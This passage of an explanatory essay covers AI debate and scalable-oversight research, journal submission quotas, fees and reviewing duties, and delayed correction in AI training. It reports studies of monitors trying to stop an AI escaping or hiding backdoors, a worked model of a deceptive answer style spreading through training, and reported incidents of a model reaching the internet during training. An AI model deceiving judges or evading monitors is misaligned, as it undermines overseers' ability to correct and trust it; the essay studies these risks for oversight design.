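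The protocol's designers replied that it is progress to stop a liar from winning when the honest side has only similar computing power. Earlier protocols that followed one branch could not guarantee this. The designers added that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence for the truth, but agreed that only experiments can show how often such evidence exists. In the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety.

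Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the use. Someone training an AI system may accept withholding reward from good arguments if that also keeps reward from bad ones. A mathematics journal cannot reject good arguments this way, because most proofs are chains in which every step is necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checkable proofs of mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

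Another difficulty is that the limit on Bob's work grows quickly with q, the number of subclaims in each round, because it contains the factor 2^(3q). This factor is 512 with three subclaims and about a billion with ten, so debaters have to use few subclaims at a time. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so nobody can use it in practice, and training would have to find a good strategy some other way. Guan and Hou tested the protocol with trained language models in *When Debate Fails* and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

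Researchers are still trying to improve on these guarantees. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a newer protocol and describes the earlier one as avoiding obfuscation only for problems that debaters can divide up stably enough. Even a perfect protocol would be just one part of a case that an AI system is safe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl (2025) argues that such a case would have to establish that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that the setting tolerates some errors.

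### When the checker is weaker than the arguer

Bob's guarantee assumes that he can draw on the same abilities as Alice. In practice the checker may be weaker than the system it checks, because it is older or because people chose a checker they trust more. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how much this difference in ability matters by having language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an adversary.

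In Debate, the guard is a judge who must choose the right side after three rounds of argument. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, the guard looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as a guard and as an adversary, using the Elo system from chess. The guard's chance of winning is

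*1 ÷ (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − guard's rating) ÷ 400)).*

They then compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. On that scale, a lead of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that when the overseen system is 400 general Elo points stronger than its overseer, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate's lead is smaller than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random players almost never win the other games.

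These estimates already allow for help from models of intermediate strength, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. Each gap is smaller, but oversight has to succeed at every step. If each of ten steps had a 95% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best when the game strongly favours the adversary.

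The trends are more encouraging for debate than the 51.7% figure is. More capable models were better judges, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped adversaries more than guards, but this was because more capable adversaries wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better. These results come from simplified games in which researchers told models to deceive. A model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

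A checker can also fall behind when the arguer isn't trying to deceive it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 models as checkers of answers from 15 models. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Strong models tended to carry an early mistake through consistently, without the contradictions common in weak models' answers. A journal that kept the same AI checker as authors used stronger models could therefore miss more errors each year, even if the number of papers stayed the same.

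A separate critic may help a weak judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes that debate is useful when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In one comparison, the critic and the judge were the same underlying model, and debate still beat a format with no independent critic by 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that a single opening critique worked as well as a longer debate in tests on code, logic and maths. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an additional rebuttal helped in training experiments with a weakened judge.

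Very weak judges may do better when the AI systems cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI systems work through their disagreement step by step. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger groups. This is probably because weak judges find it easier to check an agreed answer than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. However, they would also have trouble noticing if both systems had agreed on something false.

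## The view that arguing must be made costly again

If AI has removed the effort of writing, a journal can make a rule that puts a burden back on authors. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, describes the academic paper as a kind of proof of work, because a polished one used to take months. Reformers have proposed four replacements for that lost effort: a limit on submissions, a fee, a duty to review other people's papers, and a puzzle that the sender's computer must solve. The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (2026) introduced its submission limit largely because AI had changed how much effort and time it takes to write a manuscript.

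Any of these can reduce the number of papers, but making the weak ones drop out first is harder. That depends on who bears the burden and what they know about their own work.

### Quotas

A submission quota allows each person a fixed number of submissions in a given period. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, examines how a quota, besides reducing volume, leads authors to screen their own work. An author with more manuscripts than the quota allows has to choose among them, and so submits the best ones. The editor doesn't have to judge quality or detect AI use, because the author does the sorting.

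Lawford gives each manuscript a random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The best K then have an expected average value of

*1 − (K + 1) ÷ (2(M + 1)).*

If manuscript quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, an author who has two submission slots and picks the best two of ten manuscripts will submit work with an average quality of about 0.86. With twenty manuscripts to choose from, the average is about 0.93. An author who submitted everything would average 0.5. So when AI helps an author with limited slots write more manuscripts, reviewers see better ones, because the author submits a new manuscript only if it replaces a weaker one.

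This is consistent with Achim's seemingly opposite result, that reviewers establish less when writing is easier, because the authors' incentives differ. Achim's researchers have one paper each, and the weak ones want to pass as strong. Lawford's authors only compare their own manuscripts, and they have no reason to submit the worse one. A quota therefore selects each author's best work without removing weak authors, so someone with twenty poor manuscripts still gets two slots.

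The model also assumes that authors can rank their own work. Only the order matters, so overconfidence does no harm. Lawford cites a survey at a computer science conference in which the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 25%. He also cites a study of ICML in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. This is good evidence that authors who know their papers well can rank them, although citations don't measure soundness. But somebody with twenty AI-written manuscripts may not have read them carefully. If the ranking is guesswork, the average falls back to 0.5 and the quota only limits volume.

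### Sharing a quota among co-authors

Most submission quotas count a joint paper in full against every co-author's limit. If a senior researcher has used up the limit, a junior colleague may be unable to submit their joint paper despite having submitted nothing else. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that when there are more than three authors, organisers cannot reject papers purely for exceeding a limit without hurting innocent co-authors.

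Dividing the charge equally would be easy to exploit. Each of five authors would pay a fifth of a paper, so anyone could submit five times as many by adding four names. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, proposes a charge that falls more slowly. The organisers choose N₁, the number of papers that somebody who always writes alone may submit, and N∞, a ceiling that nobody can exceed however many co-authors they have. Each author starts with a budget of N₁, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

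*N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞) ÷ H,*

where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*a*. Suppose N₁ is 2 and N∞ is 20. With five authors H is about 2.28, so each pays 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 2.28, or about 0.49. They can afford four such papers.

| Authors on each paper | Papers allowed if each author pays in full | Papers allowed if authors split the charge equally | Papers allowed under Shah's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
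| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 5 |

Shah takes H from a model, supported by survey data from several fields, in which readers give a paper's lead author 1/H of the credit. With a budget of 2, someone who writes alone can submit two papers and get full credit for both. If they add four spurious names to each paper, they can submit four, but they get only 0.44 of the credit for each, or about 1.75 in total. Two authors who add each other to their solo papers don't gain either, since each then uses 1.4 of their budget on two half-shared papers instead of 1 on a single solo paper. However, this protection depends on credit really being diluted. If an employer simply counts the papers on a CV, authors can still benefit from adding spurious names so that they can submit four papers instead of two.

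### Fees

A fee lets authors submit as many papers as they pay for. Lawford compares it with a quota that gives reviewers the same amount of work. Suppose each author has ten manuscripts, and a fee makes it worthwhile to submit only those worth more than 0.8. Authors then submit two each on average, as they would under a quota of two, but the average value of the submitted papers is 0.90 instead of 0.86. The fee does better because an author with four excellent manuscripts can submit all four, and an author with none submits nothing.

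But the same fee can weigh more heavily on some people than on others. Suppose half the authors barely notice it and submit everything above 0.68, while the other half submit only what is above 0.92. The first group submits 3.2 papers each on average and the second 0.8. The reviewers' workload hasn't changed, but the average value has fallen to 0.864, almost exactly what the quota achieves. In this example, the authors' sensitivity to the fee has a standard deviation of 15% of its mean. If authors are equally good on average and the fee does not exclude anyone completely, the quota is at least as good when

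*(standard deviation ÷ mean)² ≥ K ÷ ((M − K)(M + 1)).*

The critical variation is 0.151 for ten manuscripts and two slots, and about 0.07 for twenty manuscripts. Real variation is probably well above 0.15. The quota needs even less variation to outperform the fee if better authors are more sensitive, but the fee performs better if weaker authors are. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, finds a median fee of $143 among economics journals that charge one. A professor with a grant may hardly notice that fee, and a student in a poor country may be unable to pay it.

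More manuscripts make the problem worse, because the fee has to rise to keep the reviewers' workload the same. If half the authors are 50% more sensitive to the fee than the rest, that half submits nothing once each author has twelve manuscripts. The submitted papers then have an average value of 0.83, compared with 0.88 under a quota of two per author. The more sensitive authors are shut out completely only if there is a limit on how valuable a manuscript can be. Without a limit, they would still occasionally have a paper worth the fee.

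In Fourie's model, an author rejected by one journal can try the next one down, so acceptance is worth only the difference in value between the two. Suppose the better journal is worth $10,000 more to the author, the chance of acceptance is 10%, and months of waiting are as bad for the author as losing $700. The author will then pay up to $1,000 − $700 = $300 to submit. An author who badly needs a publication might pay more to submit a worse paper. Fees therefore select for how much authors want to be published, which selects for quality only if authors with better papers want it more.

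A fee at one journal also may not save reviewers any work, because a deterred author may send the paper straight to a cheaper journal, which needs reviewers too. Fourie shows that the total number of reviews falls only if authors give up, try fewer journals or switch to journals that use fewer reviews. Fees also have to be large to deter a mass producer. A fee of $143 would raise the cost of a $15 AI-written paper to $158, which would keep out hopeless papers but very few others. If a publication were worth $10,000, the author would need a 1.6% chance of acceptance to make submitting worthwhile, up from 0.15% without the fee.

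### Reciprocal reviewing

Reciprocal reviewing requires authors to review as many papers as their own submissions need reviews. If each paper needs three reviews, the invented journal's 2,000 papers a month would need 6,000, and their authors would promise 6,000. Supply would still match demand at 20,000 papers. Someone who produced ten papers in an afternoon would owe 30 reviews, or about 100 hours of reading if each review took a little over three hours.

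Authors owe more reviews each time they resubmit. A paper that two journals reject and a third accepts has used nine reviews, three at each journal. Parra, Haiduc and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering*, support the goal that researchers review as much as they are reviewed, but note that nobody can track or enforce this across separate journals and conferences. Fox and Petchey proposed a common currency, PubCreds, which researchers would earn by reviewing and spend on submissions. They left open what should happen to newcomers, who have had no chance to earn any.

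Simpler rules can fail to deter authors from submitting many papers. *Governance Outruns Analysis* (2026) models a rule that requires three reviews from an author with one or two papers and six from an author with three or more. Papers after the third therefore add no further reviewing duty. In the model, authors either stop at two papers or submit as many as they can. Each author's share of the reviews a paper needs is about 0.67, so an author with nine or more papers uses more than the six reviews they provide.

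A more serious problem is that this arithmetic counts reviews but ignores their quality. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) calls compulsory reviewing "a slow-acting poison" because it forces people to review work outside their expertise, and they respond with rushed or formulaic reports. It recommends exemptions, and credits to attract willing reviewers. But *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026) points out that credits reward a submitted review whether or not it is useful. An author can also have AI write the review, which cuts the 100 hours to almost nothing. If that makes reviews less accurate, it could set off Bergstrom and Gross's loop, in which careless reviewing attracts weaker papers. An editor could prevent this by grading the reviews, but grading also takes expert time.

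### Computational cost

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that a computer should have to solve a puzzle before sending an email. The puzzle must take a moderate amount of work, its answer must be easy to check, and solving a thousand puzzles must take at least as much work per puzzle as solving one. A puzzle that takes ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check would be suitable.

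One of their puzzles uses square roots. The sender's computer turns the message, the recipient's address and the time into a number, say 13. It then looks for a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by a given prime. If the prime is 23, 6 works, because 36 is 23 + 13. To check this, the recipient's computer only has to square 6 and find the remainder. With a prime of about 300 digits, finding the answer takes far more work than checking it. Since the puzzle depends on the recipient and the time, the sender needs a new answer for every email.

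If each email takes ten seconds of computation to send, one computer can send at most 8,640 a day, which is plenty for a private person but very few for a spammer. Dwork and Naor preferred requiring computation to charging a fee, which they thought would discourage friends and colleagues from writing to each other.

Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. Spammers often use computers they have taken over with viruses, so the puzzles don't use up their own computing power. If spammers controlled a million machines, keeping spam to 1% of legitimate email would require puzzles that take 346 seconds each, which would limit each machine to 250 messages a day. From what customers of a large British internet provider actually sent, Laurie and Clayton found that puzzles this hard would have inconvenienced 13% of legitimate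 senders, because many people send email in short bursts. A commentator on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, reports that Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable.

Puzzles would suit journals even less well. Laurie and Clayton put the cost of running a PC at about a dollar a day. At that rate, a puzzle that cost as much to solve as a $143 fee would occupy an author's only computer for almost five months, while somebody with a thousand machines could solve it in under four hours. The computation also serves no purpose except deterrence, which Dwork and Naor regretted, whereas a reviewing duty produces reviews.

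### Poor authors, productive authors and false names

Critics object that fees exclude the poor. Journals can offer waivers, and 88 of the 500 in Fourie's census do so for authors in low-income countries. But a waiver removes the deterrent for anyone who gets one, so journals may have to ration waivers as well. IJCAI-ECAI 2026, an AI conference, compromises by charging $100 per paper but nothing if none of the paper's authors appears on another submission. Puzzles could in principle be fairer than money. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, Dwork, Goldberg and Naor (2003) designed one that relies on a computer's memory, and a cheap television set-top box was only about four times slower at it than a workstation, a much smaller gap than the differences in people's incomes.

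Quotas have a corresponding problem with productive authors. In Lawford's example of an author with ten manuscripts and two slots, the best manuscript left out has an expected value of 0.73, well above the average of 0.5. The author can wait for the next period or submit it to another journal, though that moves the reviewing there. Shah suggests journals could return some quota for accepted papers and give more to reviewers. Lawford considers letting authors trade their slots, which would help productive authors but would no longer guarantee everyone a share of reviewers' time. He sees more merit in combining a quota with a fee, so that the quota stops extreme cases and the fee can stay moderate.

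A quota of two papers per person does little to stop somebody who can submit 1,000 under 500 false names. Fees work better because that person still has to pay for every paper, unless each new name gets a free first paper or the money is stolen. Journals have some natural protection, because a paper under an invented name does nothing for its author's career. This wouldn't stop denominator gaming, where the fake papers are meant to be rejected and the names on them don't matter.

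In *When Proof of Work Works*, Liu and Camp (2006) address both false names and hijacked machines by giving newcomers harder puzzles until they have earned a good reputation. In their simulation, an unknown sender faces puzzles that take 350 seconds. After 14 emails without any spam, the puzzles take 10 seconds, but a single detected spam makes them hard again. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of good emails, honest senders spend an average of 52 seconds per email and spammers about 349. A new identity is then of little use, because it starts with the hardest puzzles. A journal with quotas could similarly give unknown authors fewer slots, but this would be hard on honest beginners. It would also require somebody to recognise bad papers reliably and soon, which is much harder than recognising spam.

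### Scarcity in AI debate

People who train AI debaters don't have most of these problems. They set the number of debaters, turns and words, and no debater can open a second account. If two debaters each get three turns of up to 200 words, the judge reads at most 1,200 words. That takes about six minutes, so 100 hours are enough to judge 1,000 debates.

A word limit doesn't stop obfuscation, though. The claim about a large number's prime factors fits in a sentence, and Barnes and Christiano's branching arguments can keep a debate short because most of the argument is left unwritten. A tighter limit would also hurt honest debaters, who often need long arguments.

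Lawford's selection effect may even work in the wrong direction here. In his model, authors submit their best manuscripts because they expect to gain more from better work. A debater is rewarded by the judge's verdict, so a debater with one slot will choose the argument most likely to persuade the judge. If "value" in Lawford's formula means persuasiveness, the best of ten arguments scores 0.91 on average and the best of a hundred scores 0.99, whether or not they are sound. An honest debater gets the same benefit from choosing. Limiting slots therefore favors true answers only if the best honest argument tends to beat the best misleading one, which is what Irving and colleagues hoped to establish in the first place.

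Trainers could also subtract points for every word or claim. This would encourage brevity, but a false claim would lose as many points as a true one, so the penalty would not work as a costly signal. Prover-estimator debate comes closer because it penalises a debater who misstates the direction of an error, but it reliably favours honesty only when the argument is stable.

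## The view that late correction cannot govern AI training

The fourth view is that late correction cannot govern AI training, because a mistaken verdict has already changed the system that writes the next argument. A journal, by contrast, can still retract a bad paper ten years after accepting it. No single source seems to state this view in full, but several contain parts of it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model how rewards spread one kind of answer at the expense of others. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most guarantees about learning assume that every mistake is recoverable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* comes close to the full view, calling for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run (reward-based training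 of the most advanced models).

### How a reward changes a model

Rad and colleagues describe a common training loop in which the model writes several answers to the same question and a checker scores them. The training software compares each score with the group's average, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers that beat the average more likely and the others less likely. The adjusted model then writes the next batch. In AI debate, the score comes from the judge's verdict.

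This works like natural selection. A style of answer spreads if it scores better than the model's average output, whether or not it deserves to. In the simplest version of Rad and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on the sign of

*J = share of right answers the checker passes − share of wrong answers it passes.*

If J is positive, wrong answers gradually die out, and the checker's mistakes only slow this down. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a small language model on Python programming tasks with deliberately corrupted scores, its accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted.

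So trainers don't have to correct every wrong verdict. A judge who passes 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.3, which is good enough even if nobody revisits a decision. Buhl also expects random errors to cancel out over training, but worries about systematic ones. If the same judge passes 80% of the answers written in one deceptive style, training will favor that style over honest answers, however many other wrong answers the judge rejects.

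### A flaw found after 1,000 updates

In an invented example, 1% of a debater's outputs use a deceptive style that judges slightly favour. Each update multiplies the odds of this style (the ratio of deceptive outputs to all others) by e^0.01, an increase of about 1%. After *t* updates the odds are

*e^(0.01t) ÷ 99.*

If the model writes 100 outputs per update, the style spreads like this:

| Updates | Deceptive share of current outputs | Deceptive outputs so far | All outputs so far |
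|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.7% | about 170 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 6.9% | about 620 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 60% | about 9,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | about 54,000 | 100,000 |

If someone finds the flaw after 200 updates, the model they have to repair is still mostly honest. After 1,000 updates, almost all of the model's outputs are deceptive, and deceptive outputs make up more than half of its training record. A second model trained on that record would also learn the deceptive style.

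Kempe's false proof was easier to isolate than a mistaken verdict used to train a model. It appeared in one volume of one journal, where Heawood could point to it, and Kempe was still alive to admit the mistake. A verdict has no separate place in a model's weights that anyone could mark as retracted. Each update changes a great many weights slightly, and later updates build on the result. Science has a similar problem, since people who win posts with bad papers go on to train students, but that takes years.

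The constant multiplier probably exaggerates the early growth. In Rad and colleagues' model of one popular training method, the exponent varies roughly with p(1 − p), where p is the style's current share, so it is about 25 times smaller at 1% than at 50%. If the exponent reaches 0.01 only when half the outputs are deceptive, the style needs about 2,700 updates to reach that share instead of 460, and nearly 1,300 of them are spent growing from 1% to 2%. This gives people more time to notice the style, but for much of that time it appears in only one or two of every hundred outputs.

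### Why training may be easier to correct than science

Engineers can save copies of a model's weights during training. If they discover after 1,000 updates that the judges were fooled, they can restore the copy saved before those updates, correct the verdicts and repeat the run. The discarded updates have no effect on the restored model, whereas mathematicians could not be made to forget Kempe's 1879 proof.

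They can also keep training the same model with better judges. If those judges divide the odds of the deceptive style by e^0.01 at each update, its share returns to 1% after another 1,000 updates. This works only if the model still gives some honest answers. As Rad and colleagues note, rewards can strengthen only what a model sometimes does already.

Paul Christiano, one of the proposers of AI debate, set out when such correction is enough in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than retraining takes. When circumstances change, the model may behave badly for a while. The trainers add the new cases to its data, and its behaviour improves before anything irreversible happens. Compared with a model that does what its developers want, the total loss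 should then be at most about

*D × k × √T,*

ignoring a constant factor. D is the most that one decision can cost, k is the delay before training takes account of a decision, and T is the number of decisions.

Suppose D is 1 and k is 10. The loss is at most 1,000 over the first 10,000 decisions and 10,000 over the first million, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. But if k is 1,000, the limit after a million decisions is a million, the same loss as getting every decision as wrong as possible. The time humans take to detect an error effectively adds to k, because trainers cannot use a correct verdict until someone has reached it.

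Christiano admits that this limit can be proved only for convex problems, in which a learner that keeps making small improvements cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but he expects something similar to hold there.

### Irreversible acts and errors nobody finds

Under the low-stakes formula, the average loss shrinks but the total loss keeps growing. This is acceptable if people can correct each error, but not if each one causes permanent damage. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore sets a stricter goal for such cases, requiring the total loss to approach zero as the learning period gets longer.

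Plaut and colleagues multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so a system that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of getting through all of them safely. They prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The learner can come to ask only rarely if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies agents that have no mentor but can choose to do nothing when a situation looks unfamiliar.

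A debater that only writes text for a judge can do little permanent harm during training, but a model with access to tools can do more, because restoring its old weights does not unsend a message or repair a computer it has damaged. OpenAI paused training after a model got onto the internet in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company describes training without live internet access as the responsible approach.

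Errors that nobody finds are a different problem, because retraining on the wrong verdicts strengthens them. Buhl applies the low-stakes argument to a model that its developers keep training through debate while they use it, and adds a term for mistakes that the reward does not catch. If m is the share of decisions with such a mistake, the limit becomes roughly

*D × k × √T + D × m × T.*

If D is 1, k is 10 and m is 1%, then after 10,000 decisions missed errors add 100 to the possible loss and delay adds 1,000. After a million decisions, each adds 10,000. After 100 million, missed errors add a million and delay adds 100,000. Retraining more often reduces only the loss from delay. Obfuscated arguments count as missed errors whenever the judge rules in their favour.

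Christiano describes how a low-stakes setting can still be unsafe. No single decision does much damage, but things get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people cannot understand. He also concedes that the right decision can depend on facts that take years to emerge. In those cases, trainers have to reward what looks best at the time.

### Withholding reward until someone has tested the claim

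One fix is to wait to update the weights until an experiment, a program run or a second judge has tested the winning answer. The main drawback is delay. If a test takes a week and every update waits for the previous batch of tests, 1,000 updates take 19 years. Trainers can avoid the wait by continuing to train the debaters during the tests, but each result then concerns an argument by an older version of the model.

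Research on learning in games gives some idea of how late correction affects training. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, studied matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. The stable solution is for both to choose at random. In a simplified version of the game, a standard learning method settles on this solution when results arrive at once, but a delay of one round makes it spiral away because each player is reacting to what the other used to do. Fujimoto and colleagues fix this by giving more weight to a prediction of the next reward. However, with a delay of *m* rounds they also have to make the learning steps (*m* + 1)(*m* + 2)/2 times smaller, which is 3 times smaller for a delay of one round and 66 times smaller for ten.

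A newer method by Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays*, copes with delays that vary and that nobody knows in advance. When both players use it, the amount they could still gain by changing strategy is at most proportional to

*(largest number of results outstanding at once + 1) ÷ number of rounds.*

With 100 results outstanding, this guarantee requires about 101 times as many rounds as with none to reach the same accuracy. Delay therefore slows learning in these games without preventing it. The proofs cover games with a much simpler mathematical structure than debates between language models, and they assume that each result is correct when it arrives. Delay may also do more harm in debate than in some other settings. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay multiplies a learner's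 losses in adversarial problems but only adds to them when the problems come at random.

Developers can hold back whole training runs as well as single rewards. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it trained and tested on a smaller scale, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements for evidence during training slow its releases.

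Retesting only some answers takes less work, but it can correct errors only in the answers chosen. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes an "appeals" design in which a quick rule-based checker scores every answer and a language model rechecks the ones the checker rejected. This recovers correct answers that the rules failed to recognise, but misses deceptive answers that passed, because the model reviews only rejections. Debate could do better, because a debater who loses through a wrong verdict can appeal.

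For outputs that could do lasting harm, Buhl would also withhold the output itself. An AI system would do research in a sealed data centre, and people would use its paper only if judges found it true in all *n* debates. As with copied checkers, the extra debates add little protection if every judge has the same blind spot. They also make it more likely that a sound paper is rejected. A sound paper with a 90% chance of passing each debate has only a 59% chance of passing five independent ones.

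### Rolling back and retraining

Until someone finds a flaw, rollback requires only storage for the old weights. After that it can take a lot of work. Once one verdict changed, the model would start writing different arguments that need new verdicts, so relabelling the old ones is not enough. Repeating the run in the invented example takes 100,000 new verdicts, which would take human judges 10,000 hours at six minutes per debate. A model trained to imitate the judges would be much faster, but the trainers would first have to stop it from favouring the deceptive style. Otherwise the repeated run would end like the first one, since 1% of the outputs were deceptive from the beginning.

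The trainers also lose anything useful the model learned in the discarded updates. They lose less if they save a copy of the model every 100 updates and go back only as far as necessary. But they need to know when the style began to spread to choose the right copy.

Rollback also doesn't change anything outside the model. If another company has trained a model on its outputs, or an engineer has built something that relies on one of its false answers, restoring the earlier weights won't undo that.

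### Re-judging old arguments

Trainers can also keep the old debates and give them to a later, stronger judge, which requires reliable records. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends write-once storage for transcripts so that nobody can alter them afterwards.

Re-judging can take little work because it requires no new arguments and a sample may be enough. In the invented example, about 620 of the first 20,000 outputs are deceptive. A judge who can recognise the style and reads a random 1% of the 20,000 will see about six deceptive outputs, with a 0.2% chance of seeing none. OpenAI has tried something similar by replaying the record of a security incident through newer monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the alarm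 came more than 30 hours before the worst damage occurred. But OpenAI already knew about the incident, so this was easier than finding an unknown flaw.

The new verdicts can also serve as late rewards. Suppose the first judge keeps multiplying the odds of the deceptive style by e^0.01 at each update, while each later re-judgment divides them by e^0.02, which cancels the original reward and adds a penalty of the same size. If re-judging happens 200 updates later, the style peaks at 6.9% of outputs and is back to 1% by update 400. With a lag of 1,000 updates, it peaks at 99.6% and does not return to 1% until update 2,000. Real corrections would probably be less precise, because they would apply to arguments that the current model might no longer make.

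All of this depends on the later judge being better at recognising the particular flaw, and a more capable judge is not necessarily better at that. If the trainers trained the new judge on the old one's verdicts, it may well favour the same deceptive style and confirm those verdicts.

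## Whether submissions have outrun reviewers in science

If AI has made writing so easy that human checkers can't keep up, journals should be receiving more papers than they can review and publishing more bad ones. There is plenty of evidence that submissions have grown, but much less about how the quality of accepted papers has changed.

### How fast submissions have grown

*Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) reports figures from ScholarOne, the submission system Dahl manages. Journals using it received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025, after growth of 17% the year before. If growth stayed at 33% a year, submissions would double in about two and a half years.

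MDPI, a large open-access publisher, reports in *Scaling Open Access with Integrity* (2026) that it received more than 669,000 manuscripts in 2025, only 12% more than in 2024. Springer Nature reports in *Delivering value for our authors and wider community* that it accepted 23.6% of submissions in 2021 and 16.3% in 2025, so it handled about six submissions for every paper it accepted in 2025, up from about four in 2021.

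On ScholarOne, submissions grew fastest at the smallest journals. They rose by 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, and by 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Some of this difference is probably regression to the mean, since a journal that usually gets 15 papers but happened to get 10 in 2025 would grow by 50% just by returning to normal. An 81% rise means only about a dozen more papers a quarter for the smallest journals, but Dahl points out that they often rely on part-time editors and volunteers.

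Editors have dealt with much of the growth in submissions by rejecting papers without review. Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections on ScholarOne rose by 72%, while all decisions on submissions rose by 43%. The number of desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49. These figures imply that acceptances rose by only about 17%, and that there were roughly seven additional desk rejections for each additional acceptance.

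### What happened at *Organization Science*

The most detailed records come from *Organization Science*, a management journal. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied its 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 and 10,389 reviews. They are the journal's AI task force, so they could also examine rejected papers, which outsiders rarely see. They ran the abstracts through Pangram, a commercial AI detector that scores text from 0% (human) to 100% (AI).

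The journal received 42% more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. Gartenberg and colleagues call the earlier period "before ChatGPT", but ChatGPT came out in the middle of it. If AI had already increased submissions in 2023, the 42% understates the change.

The number of papers scoring below 15% fell while every higher band grew, and by February 2026 most submissions contained some AI writing. The growth was therefore among papers with AI writing, but this doesn't prove that AI caused it. Suppose a journal used to receive 100 human-written papers a month and now receives 142, of which 60 are human-written and 82 contain AI writing. About 40 of the 82 may come from people who would have submitted anyway but now write with AI. The other 42 might exist only because of AI, or they might come from new authors who would otherwise have written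 without it.

Papers with a lot of AI writing did badly. These are the results for papers submitted after ChatGPT's release:

| AI score of abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers scoring above 30% made up 25% of submissions but only 18% of the papers that editors sent to reviewers. Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors mostly reacted to the quality of the papers without realising that AI had written them. However, when the researchers compared papers by the same author, AI use made no significant difference to the editors' decisions. The gap may therefore exist because weaker authors use AI more, rather than because AI makes a given author's papers worse.

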